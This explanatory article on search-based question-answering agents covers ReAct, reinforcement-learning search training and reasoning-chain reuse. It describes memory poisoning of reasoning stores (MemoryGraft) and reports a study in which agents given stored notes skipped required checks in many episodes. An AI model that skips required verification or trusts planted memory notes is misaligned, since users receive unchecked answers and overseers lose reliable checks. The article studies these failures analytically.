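# Reusing stored reasoning in question-answering agents that search, and the risk of skipped verification

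## How a ReAct agent answers a question by searching

A question-answering agent is a program that uses a language model to search for evidence and answer questions. Some of these agents save the reasoning that led to each answer and retrieve it when a similar question arrives, so they don't have to work everything out again. But saved reasoning often includes remarks that a fact has already been checked, and an agent that reads such a remark may answer without checking for itself. The remark may be out of date or belong to a different question, and in some cases an attacker wrote it. How this goes wrong depends on how the agent searches before it has any saved reasoning to use.

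### Agents, prompts and tool calls

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation one token (a small piece of text) at a time. On its own, it cannot open a web page and can use only the prompt and the information stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

An agent gets around this limit by running the model in a loop. Ordinary code scans the model's output for tool calls, which are requests in an agreed format, such as a request to search for a name. The code runs the search, adds the result to the prompt, and lets the model continue. Because the model only writes text, it can claim that a search took place when none did, and only the code has a direct record of which searches ran.

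The simplest way to show a model what form its requests should take is to put a few worked examples in the prompt for it to imitate. These are called in-context examples, and they don't change the model's parameters. The same method can get a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain of thought.

### Thoughts as actions

ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, combines written reasoning with tool calls. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from the standard description of an agent in an environment. At step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ from a set of permitted actions $A$. It chooses the action using a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, the probability of each action given the context $c_t$, which consists of all observations and actions so far.

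ReAct enlarges the agent's set of actions from $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language, so writing any piece of text counts as an action. Such text is called a thought. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, on which the next action depends. The record of an agent's thoughts on a task is its reasoning trace, and people who store traces often keep the actions and observations with them.

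The formula puts search results, which come from outside the model, in the same context as thoughts, which contain only what the model wrote. Later steps depend on both.

For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave the agent three actions over Wikipedia. *Search* takes the name of an entity and returns the first five sentences of its page, or five similar names if no such page exists. *Lookup* takes a string and returns the next sentence on the page that contains it, like a browser's find function. *Finish* takes an answer and ends the task. They kept the search tool weak to force the model to retrieve through explicit reasoning. The model was Google's PaLM-540B, which has 540 billion parameters. They left it unchanged and prompted it with a handful of hand-written examples.

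### One question, thought by thought

One of those examples asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. A person wrote the thoughts in this example, so it shows what the model was supposed to imitate, not what it did.

In its first thought, the agent plans to search for the Colorado orogeny, find the area its eastern sector reaches, and then find that area's elevation. Its first action is to search for the orogeny, which returns a general description. In its second thought, the agent notes that the description does not mention an eastern sector, so it looks up that phrase on the page and finds a sentence placing the eastern sector in the High Plains. Its third thought is that it now needs the elevation of the High Plains, but the next search returns only a notice that the name refers to two distinct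 regions. In its fourth thought, the agent picks the one in the United States. A new search gives the elevation as roughly 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The agent concludes in its fifth thought that this is the answer, and its last action is *finish*.

Yao and colleagues made their chain-of-thought prompt by deleting the actions and observations from the same ReAct examples. The chain-of-thought version still contains the claim that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains, the same elevations, and the answer. The sentence about the High Plains is practically identical in both versions, but it follows a lookup only in the ReAct version. A reader who saw only the thoughts could not tell which version included the lookup.

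The code accepts a *finish* action at any step, even if the agent has not searched. Yao and colleagues capped the number of steps at seven for this kind of question but set no minimum. The model tends to search because it imitates the examples in its prompt, and all six examples for these questions open with a search. Even these examples do not look up everything. One asks which of two documentaries, *Adam Clayton Powell* or *The Saimaa Gesture*, is about Finnish rock groups. The agent finds that the first is about a politician and answers with the second, without opening its page. This reasoning is sound if exactly one of the two films is about Finnish rock groups, but the example also shows the model that it can give an answer without looking at the page for it.

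A verification lookup is a search or page lookup that the agent makes to check a claim before answering. A skipped lookup is a verification lookup that the task required but the agent did not make. A ReAct loop allows skipped lookups and does not flag them.

### What the test questions require

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on two question-answering datasets, along with a text game and a simulated shop.

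HotpotQA is a dataset of 112,779 questions designed to require more than one document. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia passages and asked them to write questions that drew on both. The workers also marked the sentences that support each answer. Many questions depend on a "bridge entity". For example, to say when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, an agent must first work out that this is Thom Yorke and then find his birthday. This is difficult because the second search depends on the result of the first. Other questions compare two things, such as the number of teams two basketball players have played for. Some questions were easier than intended, and Yang and colleagues set aside 18,089 training questions that mostly needed only one passage.

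*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a system can check claims against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, often altering the meaning, and then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, a system must also return the sentences that justify the verdict. The guidelines told annotators not to fill gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge. For example, a page describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because dual citizenship exists. FEVER is therefore close to a direct test of looking things up, at least when the scoring includes the evidence. ReAct's *finish* action returns only a label, and Yao and colleagues reported label accuracy, which does not score the evidence.

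A third dataset, StrategyQA, was not part of the ReAct tests. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, collected 2,780 yes/no questions whose steps are implicit. Answering the question in their title means comparing Aristotle's lifetime with the invention of the laptop, though the question never mentions dates. The agent has to work out what to search for, because the question shares few words with the pages that would settle it. Each question comes with a breakdown into steps and Wikipedia paragraphs for the steps that need evidence, which shows what lookups a careful answer would involve. The final answer is less informative, because an agent that guesses yes or no will be right about half the time.

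### What ReAct achieved in 2022

The results below come from a single 2022 model and matter today mainly for the pattern they show. HotpotQA scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer.

| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no reasoning or search | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
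| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct and chain of thought | 35.1 | 64.6 |
| Best supervised systems of the time | 67.5 | 89.5 |

ReAct beat the version without thoughts on both datasets, so the thoughts helped. Searching helped on FEVER, where true and false claims may differ by a single detail, but not on HotpotQA, where ReAct scored two points below chain of thought and slightly below a model that answered directly from memory. The best results came from rules for switching between memory and search.

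The HotpotQA figures show why a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent looked it up. In *PhantomWiki*, Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) use Mozart's date of birth as an example. A model that gives the date correctly may have retrieved it or recalled it from training, and the answer alone does not show which. They therefore generated fictional worlds, with encyclopedia articles and questions, so that no model could have seen the facts before.

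Yao and colleagues studied how ReAct and chain of thought fail by hand-labelling 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs from each method. Hallucination, meaning invented facts or reasoning, accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and 0% of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including runs that kept repeating the same thought and action, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. In most of the rest, the prediction was right but did not match the reference wording.

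The zero comes from a sample of only fifty failures. If none of fifty randomly drawn cases shows a fault, the true rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual level of confidence. The published shares for ReAct's failures are also not whole numbers of runs out of fifty, so they are best treated as approximate. The zero doesn't cover ReAct's correct answers, 6% of which rested on hallucinated facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for chain of thought. The labels describe what went wrong in a run, but they don't separately count lookups that the agent should have made and did not.

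That 6% matters to anyone who plans to keep traces, because a filter that checks only the final answer will keep runs that reached it through an invented fact. Still, a collection of past runs clearly has value, since Yao and colleagues also trained smaller PaLM models on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in correct answers, and this training made ReAct the best of the four methods they compared at those sizes.

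### WebGPT, Self-Ask and IRCoT

ReAct was one of several designs from the same period, and they differ in who decides that a search will happen.

Before ReAct, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser, with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. The training data included around 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and around 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the demonstrators 56% of the time. The model did not write thoughts between actions, and it began each step with a fresh context that held only a summary of the state so far. Unlike a ReAct agent, it could compose an answer only after it had collected at least one quotation as a reference. This safeguard is modest, since one quotation may support only one sentence of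 a long answer, but the code enforces it.

Self-Ask, by Press and colleagues in 2022, prompts a model to break a question into sub-questions and sends each one to a search engine. This helps with a weakness the same researchers described, called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of cases in which a model gets each of two steps right separately but gets the combined question wrong. For example, a model might correctly name Radiohead's singer and give Thom Yorke's birthday, but fail when asked for the birthday of Radiohead's singer. The paper's experiments found the gap in newer models too, so larger stores of memorised facts have not removed the need to work in steps.

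*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) describes IRCoT, a method in which the program, rather than the model, decides when to search. The program first retrieves paragraphs using the question itself as the query. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, the program uses that sentence as the next query, and the two alternate until the model states an answer or reaches eight steps. A separate reading step produces the final answer from the collected paragraphs. With GPT-3, this improved answers by up to 15 points over a single retrieval. On IIRC, one of the four datasets, retrieval improved greatly but the answers did not, probably because GPT-3 already knew the relevant facts.

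IRCoT cannot skip a search because its program always runs one, even when none is needed. ReAct is more flexible and uses fewer searches, but it relies on the model to decide whether to search.

### Search agents in 2025 and 2026

Imitating a few examples is an unreliable way to run the loop, at least for small models. *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues, 2025) tested prompted ReAct on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, the smaller one, Qwen2-7B, reached a proper *finish* on only 47.9% of questions. Its answers scored 19.5 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference, against 27.0 with a single retrieval and 20.3 with none. Some runs failed because the program stopped any that departed from the prescribed layout. Changing how the model picked its next token raised completion to 74.5%. The loop did help on another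 dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, where the same model with ordinary decoding scored 43.1 with ReAct and 21.0 with a single retrieval.

The alternative is to train the model to search. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) traces the development from prompted methods such as ReAct and IRCoT, to models trained on examples of tool use, and then to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. This method is attractive because nobody has to write example searches for the model to copy.

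Search-R1 is the best-known system of this type. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, had the model write its reasoning, its queries and its answer between different markers. When the code finds a completed query, it runs the search and inserts the results. When it finds a completed answer, it stops. Anything else brings a prompt to rethink, up to a fixed number of actions. The reward is a single term,

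$$r(x, y) = \mathrm{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}}),$$

which is 1 if the model's answer matches the reference exactly and 0 if it does not. Over seven datasets, Search-R1 improved on retrieval baselines by 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for one with 3 billion. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also trains search through reinforcement learning and without worked reasoning to imitate.

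This reward does not depend on searching, so a correct answer from memory scores the same as one found through three searches. The instructions also allow the model to answer directly if it needs no further knowledge, and the code returns the first answer it finds without counting searches. Jin and colleagues did not enforce search because they wanted to see what behaviour would emerge without such rules. This training can teach a model that searching helps on questions it would otherwise get wrong, but it gives the model no reason to check an answer it would have got right anyway.

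During training, Search-R1's code marks every token as either written by the model or inserted from search results, and it leaves the inserted tokens out of the calculation that updates the model. The system therefore has an exact record, at least during training, of which words came from outside. Keeping that record when the text is stored is a separate design decision.

Current agents also tend to use native tool calling. In 2022 the model wrote its request within a line of text, in a format it had learned from examples. For native tool calling, developers train the model to issue a structured request, with the tool's name and inputs in separate fields, and the code returns the result in its own field. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six open-weight models this way, with a *search* tool that returns five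 excerpts and a *visit* tool that opens a full document. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents.

These agents ran a median of 14 to 33 searches per question but opened only one to three documents in full. More searching did not mean better answers. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy (74.1%) with the fewest searches, while gpt-oss-120b searched the most and had the lowest accuracy (38.0%). Accuracy correlated with the share of the relevant documents an agent found, although a correlation across six models is only suggestive. On a given question, agents that never found the decisive documents almost never answered correctly. On HotpotQA in 2022, however, answering from memory alone scored slightly higher than searching, so whether a missing lookup leads to a wrong answer depends heavily on the questions.

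ReAct's loop is still recognisable in later agents, though much of the implementation has changed. Liu and colleagues describe agents that produce a piece of reasoning and an action at each step, based on the question and everything that has happened since. The action is either a tool call, whose result is added to the history, or a final answer. The researchers allowed up to 128 turns or 150 minutes per question. An answer would end the run even on the first turn, just as *finish* did in 2022.

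## How an agent decides whether to look something up

An agent that controls its own searches can over-search, meaning it searches for something the model already knows or has already found, or under-search, meaning it skips a lookup and answers when the evidence is missing. Over-search wastes time and money. Agents do both even without stored reasoning, so anyone measuring its effect first needs to know how often the agent skips lookups without it.

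### Asking the model 21 times

One of the rules that Yao and colleagues used to combine ReAct with chain of thought decides by a vote. The program has the model answer the question $n = 21$ times from memory, with some randomness so that the answers can differ, and counts how often the commonest answer appears. If that count is $m$, the agent turns to search when

$$m < n/2 = 10.5.$$

If 11 of the 21 answers agree, the program returns that answer without searching. If only 10 agree, it starts a ReAct run.

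This rule gave the best FEVER result in the tests. The reverse rule, which starts with ReAct and falls back on the vote if ReAct runs out of steps, did best on HotpotQA, though by less than one point.

The vote measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model can consistently give a wrong one. Suppose each sample independently has a 0.7 probability of giving the same wrong answer. The chance that at least 11 of 21 samples give that answer is about 97%, so the program will nearly always return it without a search. More samples would bring that chance closer to 100%, because they better estimate how often the model gives each answer but add no outside information.

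In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent when the model's standard answer and 15 further samples are all wrong and mean the same thing. They tested Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

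They also tested a detector called semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of a model's sampled answers vary. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. On self-consistent errors it was 0.36 to 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. This failure is partly a matter of definition, since a method that looks for disagreement can't find errors that the model repeats consistently. The result on model size is more informative, because it suggests that larger models alone won't solve the problem. Using a different model helps more. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

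### Setting a threshold for uncertainty

*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) describes UALA, an agent that searches only when it is unsure. The agent first answers from memory, and the program calculates the answer's uncertainty, $u$. If $u$ is above a threshold, the agent uses its search tool. If the new answer is still too uncertain, the agent can ask a person.

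One way to calculate $u$ uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of a single answer. The program rescales them to values $z_1, \dots, z_k$ that add up to 1 and takes their entropy,

$$u = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i \log z_i.$$

Because of the rescaling, a longer answer tends to get a higher $u$ even if the model gives every word a high probability. The other way to compute $u$ is to draw nine more answers and take the share that differ from the original.

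To set the threshold, Han and colleagues ran the model on 500 training questions and kept those it answered correctly. For the single-answer version, they set it so that 90% of these correct answers had a lower $u$. About nine in ten correct answers should therefore pass without a search. But they didn't use wrong answers to set the threshold, so it doesn't control how many wrong answers also pass.

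The results below are for ChatGPT on 500 HotpotQA questions.

| Method | Exact match | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 34.8 | 0 |
| Majority vote over nine samples | 39.4 | 0 |
| ReAct | 32.0 | 2,114 |
| UALA, single answer | 38.2 | 403 |
| UALA, several answers | 39.8 | 1,183 |

UALA beat ReAct with far fewer tool calls, but a plain majority vote did about as well without searching. Skipping a search on these questions often didn't make the answers worse, and the experiment can't show how the threshold would perform on facts that weren't in the model's training data.

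Han and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to state its confidence. With a cutoff of 0.7, the agent made only 97 tool calls. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 increased this to 1,109 calls and lowered exact match from 37.2 to 34.4. They concluded that stated confidence is an unreliable guide to uncertainty.

Other designs from this period used different signals. FLARE (2023) uses token probabilities during writing to decide when to search and what to search for. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers with the help of retrieved text. Self-RAG (2024) trains the model to assess whether to retrieve and whether its output is sound. Adaptive-RAG (2024) sends questions down different retrieval routes according to their complexity.

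Since then, much of the work has moved from fixed rules to reinforcement learning. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes training that rewards tool calls when the model is uncertain and direct answers when it is confident, but notes that confidence is hard to calibrate when a model uses tools. Another survey, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), still recommends starting with a simple UALA-style threshold and tuning it for each domain.

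### HiPRAG's rewards for single steps

Search-R1's reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't show which searches were useful. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for each step. The model writes its reasoning as a series of marked steps, each of which either includes a search or relies on the model's own knowledge.

During training, the program checks each search step by having the model answer the search query on its own, without search results. If another model, GPT-4.1 mini, finds that this answer means the same as the step's conclusion, the step counts as over-search. For each step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks whether the reasoning and conclusion are correct. If they aren't, the step counts as under-search.

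The total reward for a run is

$$R = A(1-\lambda_f) + \lambda_f F + \lambda_p\, A F\, \frac{N_{\text{opt}}}{N},$$

where $A$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $F$ is 1 if the format is correct and 0 otherwise, and $N_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of the run's $N$ steps that are neither over-search nor under-search. The main experiments used $\lambda_f = 0.2$ and $\lambda_p = 0.4$. A correct, well-formatted run of four good steps therefore earns 1.4, and the same run with one bad step earns 1.3. A well-formatted run with a wrong answer earns 0.2 however good its steps were.

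Under these definitions, looking up a correct belief to be sure of it counts as over-search and lowers the reward, whereas stating the same belief without checking counts as a good step. The training therefore discourages lookups that only confirm what the model would have said anyway, although the agent can't know beforehand which lookups those will be.

The under-search rate is the share of steps without a search that contain an error, so it does not exactly measure skipped lookups. It leaves out unchecked claims that happen to be true, and it includes mistakes of logic that no search would have fixed. Even so, models trained without the step reward had high under-search rates, from 33.9% to 57.6% across six combinations of model and training algorithm. These agents had no stored reasoning from earlier questions.

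Wu and colleagues also rewarded the two kinds of step separately, using a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The scores are averages over seven question-answering datasets, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

| Step reward | Correct answers (%) | Over-search (%) | Under-search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Avoiding over-search only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
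| Avoiding under-search only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Avoiding both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Rewarding the model only for avoiding over-search raised under-search from 47.5% to 52.7%. The combined reward reached the same over-search rate with better answers. This is one comparison on one small model, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but an increase is what one would expect.

HiPRAG reduced over-search to 2.3% in a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 5.2% for the matching baseline. The larger drop in its headline claim, from more than 27% to 2.3%, uses a baseline from an earlier paper. In the matched comparison, under-search fell from 43.3% to 32.6%, so about a third of the model's unsearched steps still contained errors after training.

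### Comparing the model's belief with its action

HiPRAG needs outside models to judge every step. Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, instead use the agent's own belief about whether it can answer. At each step during training, the program shows the model the question and the search history and asks whether it can answer confidently, yes or no. The belief score is

$$b = P(\text{Yes}) - P(\text{No}).$$

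Searching when the score is positive counts as over-search, and answering when it is negative counts as under-search. A correct run earns $1 + 0.1c$, where $c$ is the share of steps at which belief and action match, and an incorrect run earns nothing. The agent must also assess a randomly suggested action (search or answer) before choosing its own.

In one of their examples, an agent trained by another method has identified the guitarist as Vivian Campbell but has not found his nationality. Its belief score is negative, indicating that it is unsure, yet it answers with the nationality of his band. MetaRAG's training would count this as under-search. If the score had wrongly indicated confidence about the nationality, it would have matched the decision to answer, and the agent would have lost the reward only because its final answer was wrong.

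An agent trained on its own belief could score misleadingly well on a measure that relies on that belief. Qi and colleagues therefore had a separate model, GLM-5.1, read the test runs and judge whether the agent should have searched again before giving each final answer. It judged 30.1% of MetaRAG's answers premature, compared with 35.6% for GiGPO, a method that assigns credit to individual steps but doesn't target early answering. Both agents used a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. This measure is closer than HiPRAG's to a rate of skipped lookups, because the judge saw the retrieved evidence and did not count cases in which the evidence was sufficient but the agent reasoned badly.

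MetaRAG averaged 1.60 searches per question and 41.7% exact match, compared with 1.32 searches and 39.8% for GiGPO. When Qi and colleagues rewarded MetaRAG only for avoiding over-search, it averaged 1.33 searches and 41.3% exact match. When they rewarded it only for avoiding under-search, it averaged 2.56 searches and 42.4%. The first reward therefore led to nearly half as many searches as the second, with accuracy about one point lower. Many builders would accept that loss if average accuracy were their only concern.

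### When more searching makes answers worse

Some questions have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines over-search more broadly, to include any search that can't improve the response. Half of the 1,188 questions in its test set are unanswerable because they concern the unknown, rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary context. The right response to such a question is to abstain, for instance by pointing out the problem.

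Nine models were each tested without search and with up to ten searches per question. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. One reason is that documents mostly record what people know. The models examined abstained correctly less than 20% of the time when the search results contained only misleading support for an answer, compared with about 90% or more when the results contained only signs that the question was unanswerable.

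Earlier turns in a conversation also affected whether the model abstained. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same last question but varied what came before it. The model was less likely to abstain after a history of answerable questions, while a history of unanswerable ones left abstention stable or slightly better. The model was therefore partly following the pattern of the earlier turns, even though they had no bearing on the last question.

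Over-search is more extreme in long research tasks. In one experiment in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an agent built on the model Nemotron had the decisive passage in its context from the start. In 19 of 51 such episodes, it still searched until it reached its 20-round limit and then gave no answer.

On BrowseComp-Plus, Liu, Zhu and their colleagues also compared agents question by question. Where the agents disagreed, those that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average and found much more of the key evidence. But a low search count can mean that an agent found what it needed early or that it gave up, and rewarding fewer searches rewards both equally.

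An agent can also look something up without checking its answer, and a count of skipped lookups will not detect this. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that agents mostly search for support for their own guesses and often fail to use evidence for the right answer even after retrieving it.

### What happens when a note says the check is done

None of these training studies gave its agent a note from an earlier task marking a fact as already checked, so we can only infer how such a note would affect an agent trained to search less.

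HiPRAG's training rewards an agent for not searching when it already has the answer. During training, that answer can come only from the model's parameters or from searches in the same run, so a stored note is a new source. The note should make the model search less if the model has learned a general habit of not searching for what seems settled, but it may make little difference if the model has learned only which facts its parameters hold. The risk of skipped verification is probably greatest when training rewards only searching less, whereas HiPRAG's combined reward also pushes the model to search when it would otherwise be wrong.

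MetaRAG suggests a more direct way that a stored note could lead an agent to skip verification. Its belief score depends on the text in the model's context, and it trains the agent to answer when that score is high. A note claiming that the evidence was found could raise the score without supplying any evidence. The effect of earlier turns on GPT-4o-mini makes this more plausible. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) also supports it, reporting that earlier dead-end work can cause an agent to continue with an unproductive approach. However, an agent that keeps searching when the decisive passage is already in its context might also ignore a note.

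The nearest test is in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026). Claude models did low-stakes coding chores during which the user told them to stop asking for confirmation, and the models wrote notes about this. The researchers then gave them the notes in simulated tasks with much higher stakes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the share of episodes in which the agent acted without a needed check rose from under 1% to between 35% and 81%, depending on the model and type of task. These were not question-answering agents, and the notes waived confirmation rather than containing a claim that a check had taken place. The researchers also did not compare models with and without training to search less.

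Some of the tasks included an optional check that the agent could run by itself, which is close to a verification lookup. On the coding tasks with such a check, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% of episodes when it had a note about confirmation. In another version of the experiment, the notes came from sessions where the user had asked only for speed, without mentioning confirmation, and Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in 72% of episodes.

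## How earlier reasoning is stored and reused

The notes in *The Memory Trap* recorded what a user had said about asking for confirmation. Many agents save a longer record, the whole reasoning trace of a successful task. The program puts this trace in the prompt when a similar question arrives, which is called reasoning-chain reuse. The agent keeps its traces in a reasoning store, a part of its lasting memory that is separate from any stored facts or documents.

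### The cycle of retrieving, answering and writing

Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, describe this cycle before showing how to attack it. The store $M$ is a set of pairs $(q_i, R_i)$, each an earlier question and the trace that answered it. For a new question $q$, the program retrieves some of these pairs and adds them to the prompt as worked examples. The agent then produces a new trace, $R_q$. If the task counts as a success, the program adds the new pair to the store:

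$$M \leftarrow M \cup \{(q, R_q)\}.$$

To find similar questions, the program uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If $E(q)$ is the vector for the question $q$, the cosine similarity between the new question and a stored one is

$$s(q, q_i) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(q_i)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(q_i) \rVert}.$$

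It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Top-k retrieval fetches the $k$ stored entries with the highest similarity. Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, then simply join these entries to the new question, so the prompt is

$$c = \text{Concat}\big(q, (q_{(1)}, R_{(1)}), \dots, (q_{(k)}, R_{(k)})\big),$$

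where the numbers in brackets give the order of similarity.

Suppose a store holds three traces and $k = 2$. The vectors in this example are invented and have two numbers each, while real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands. Each vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The new question, "What nationality is the manager of the football club that plays at Anfield?", has the vector (0.8, 0.6).

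| Stored question | Vector | Similarity to the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Who manages the football club that plays at Anfield? | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| What nationality is the manager of the football club that plays at Old Trafford? | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
| When did Anfield open? | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 |

The program adds the two traces about managers to the prompt and leaves out the one about the stadium's opening. The Anfield trace contains the name of Liverpool's manager, which the agent needs. The Old Trafford trace contains no facts about Liverpool, but it shows a sensible order of steps: find the club, then its manager, then the manager's nationality. Once the agent answers successfully, the program stores a fourth trace, which will have a similarity of 1 if someone asks exactly the same question again.

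These scores depend only on the two questions, not on the trace's age, its author, or whether its searches really ran. If Liverpool had changed managers since the program stored the Anfield trace, the trace would still score 0.96. Top-$k$ retrieval also returns $k$ entries even if the matches are poor, unless the builder sets a minimum similarity.

Developers have changed the retrieval step in several ways. Srivastava and He's agent also runs a keyword search and uses everything that either method finds, which can be up to $2k$ entries. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents ReMe, a system that compares the new task with a description of when each entry is useful. A model can then reorder the results and rewrite them as guidance for the new task. Rewriting may make an entry easier to apply, but the agent then reads one model's version of another model's summary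 of the original search results.

### Deciding that a task succeeded

The cycle depends on judging success, which is much easier in a benchmark than in ordinary use. For *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4.1 as a ReAct agent to collect traces for four datasets, including HotpotQA. The test environments counted 1,541 of the 2,310 runs as successful, and human annotators judged more than 90% of the steps in those runs reasonable. On HotpotQA, the environment can compare an answer with a reference answer. An agent in ordinary use has no reference answer, so it has to rely on the user's reaction, another model's opinion or its own.

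Even if answers are compared against a reference, a run that skipped a lookup and happened to be right would be stored as a success, and later runs could imitate it.

Cao and colleagues compared storing lessons from every new run with storing them only from successful runs. Storing everything often did worse, possibly because a single failed run gives too little information to work out what went wrong. Their program also deletes entries that don't seem to help. If the program has retrieved an entry $f$ times, and $u$ of those tasks succeeded, it removes the entry when

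$$f \geq \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{u}{f} \leq \beta,$$

where the builder chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An entry with two successes in ten retrievals has a ratio of 0.2. But a note that leads agents to skip a lookup can keep a high ratio for as long as the answers remain correct, so this rule would remove it only after it had already caused failures.

### What different systems store

The survey *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) orders memory systems by how much they abstract from the original run. The simplest store each run as one entry, with its observations and actions in order. Others keep a criticism or corrected version of a run. The most abstract extract rules from a group of similar runs, and these rules are much shorter than the runs. Shorter entries take less compute to read, but they usually leave out the observations an agent would need to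 recheck a claim.

| Stored form | Keeps | Loses | Can the agent still read the original observations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | Thoughts, actions and observations in order | Little, unless the program trims it | Yes, if the program saved the tool results |
| Reflection on a failure (Reflexion) | What went wrong and what to try next | Most of the searches and their results | No |
| General lesson (ExpeL) | Advice drawn from earlier attempts | The evidence behind the advice | No |
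| Workflow (Agent Workflow Memory) | A reusable series of steps | Results specific to one task | No |
| Reasoning strategy (ReasoningBank) | A principle drawn from successes or failures | Most details of the task | No |
| Cached plan | The steps to carry out | The results of carrying them out | No |
| Cached answer | The question and its answer | The reasoning and evidence | No, unless the entry links to them |

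Raw trajectories can be very long, so even systems that start from them may discard the observations. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) starts from coding runs of 55,000 to 170,000 tokens. A program first deletes all the tool results, which makes a run about fifteen times shorter. A model then extracts the main points into a document of about 270 tokens with four parts: locating the problem, understanding it, fixing it and verifying the fix. An agent that reads this document can learn how the earlier run tested its fix, but it has only the earlier agent's description of the result.

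Reflexion stores diagnoses of failed attempts. In the version that Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) tested, one model attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, another model reads the trajectory and writes advice for the next attempt. The agent keeps at most three of these reflections and uses them to retry the same task, so Reflexion is an early, related method rather than an example of reuse across questions.

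Shinn and colleagues reported a 20% improvement on 100 HotpotQA questions. Between attempts, however, the program compared the answer with the reference and told the agent if it was wrong. An agent in use would not get that signal, so the result is weak evidence of how much reflections would help outside a benchmark. In a test where the model received the correct passages from the start, showing it a reflection along with its previous attempt raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over showing it the previous attempt alone.

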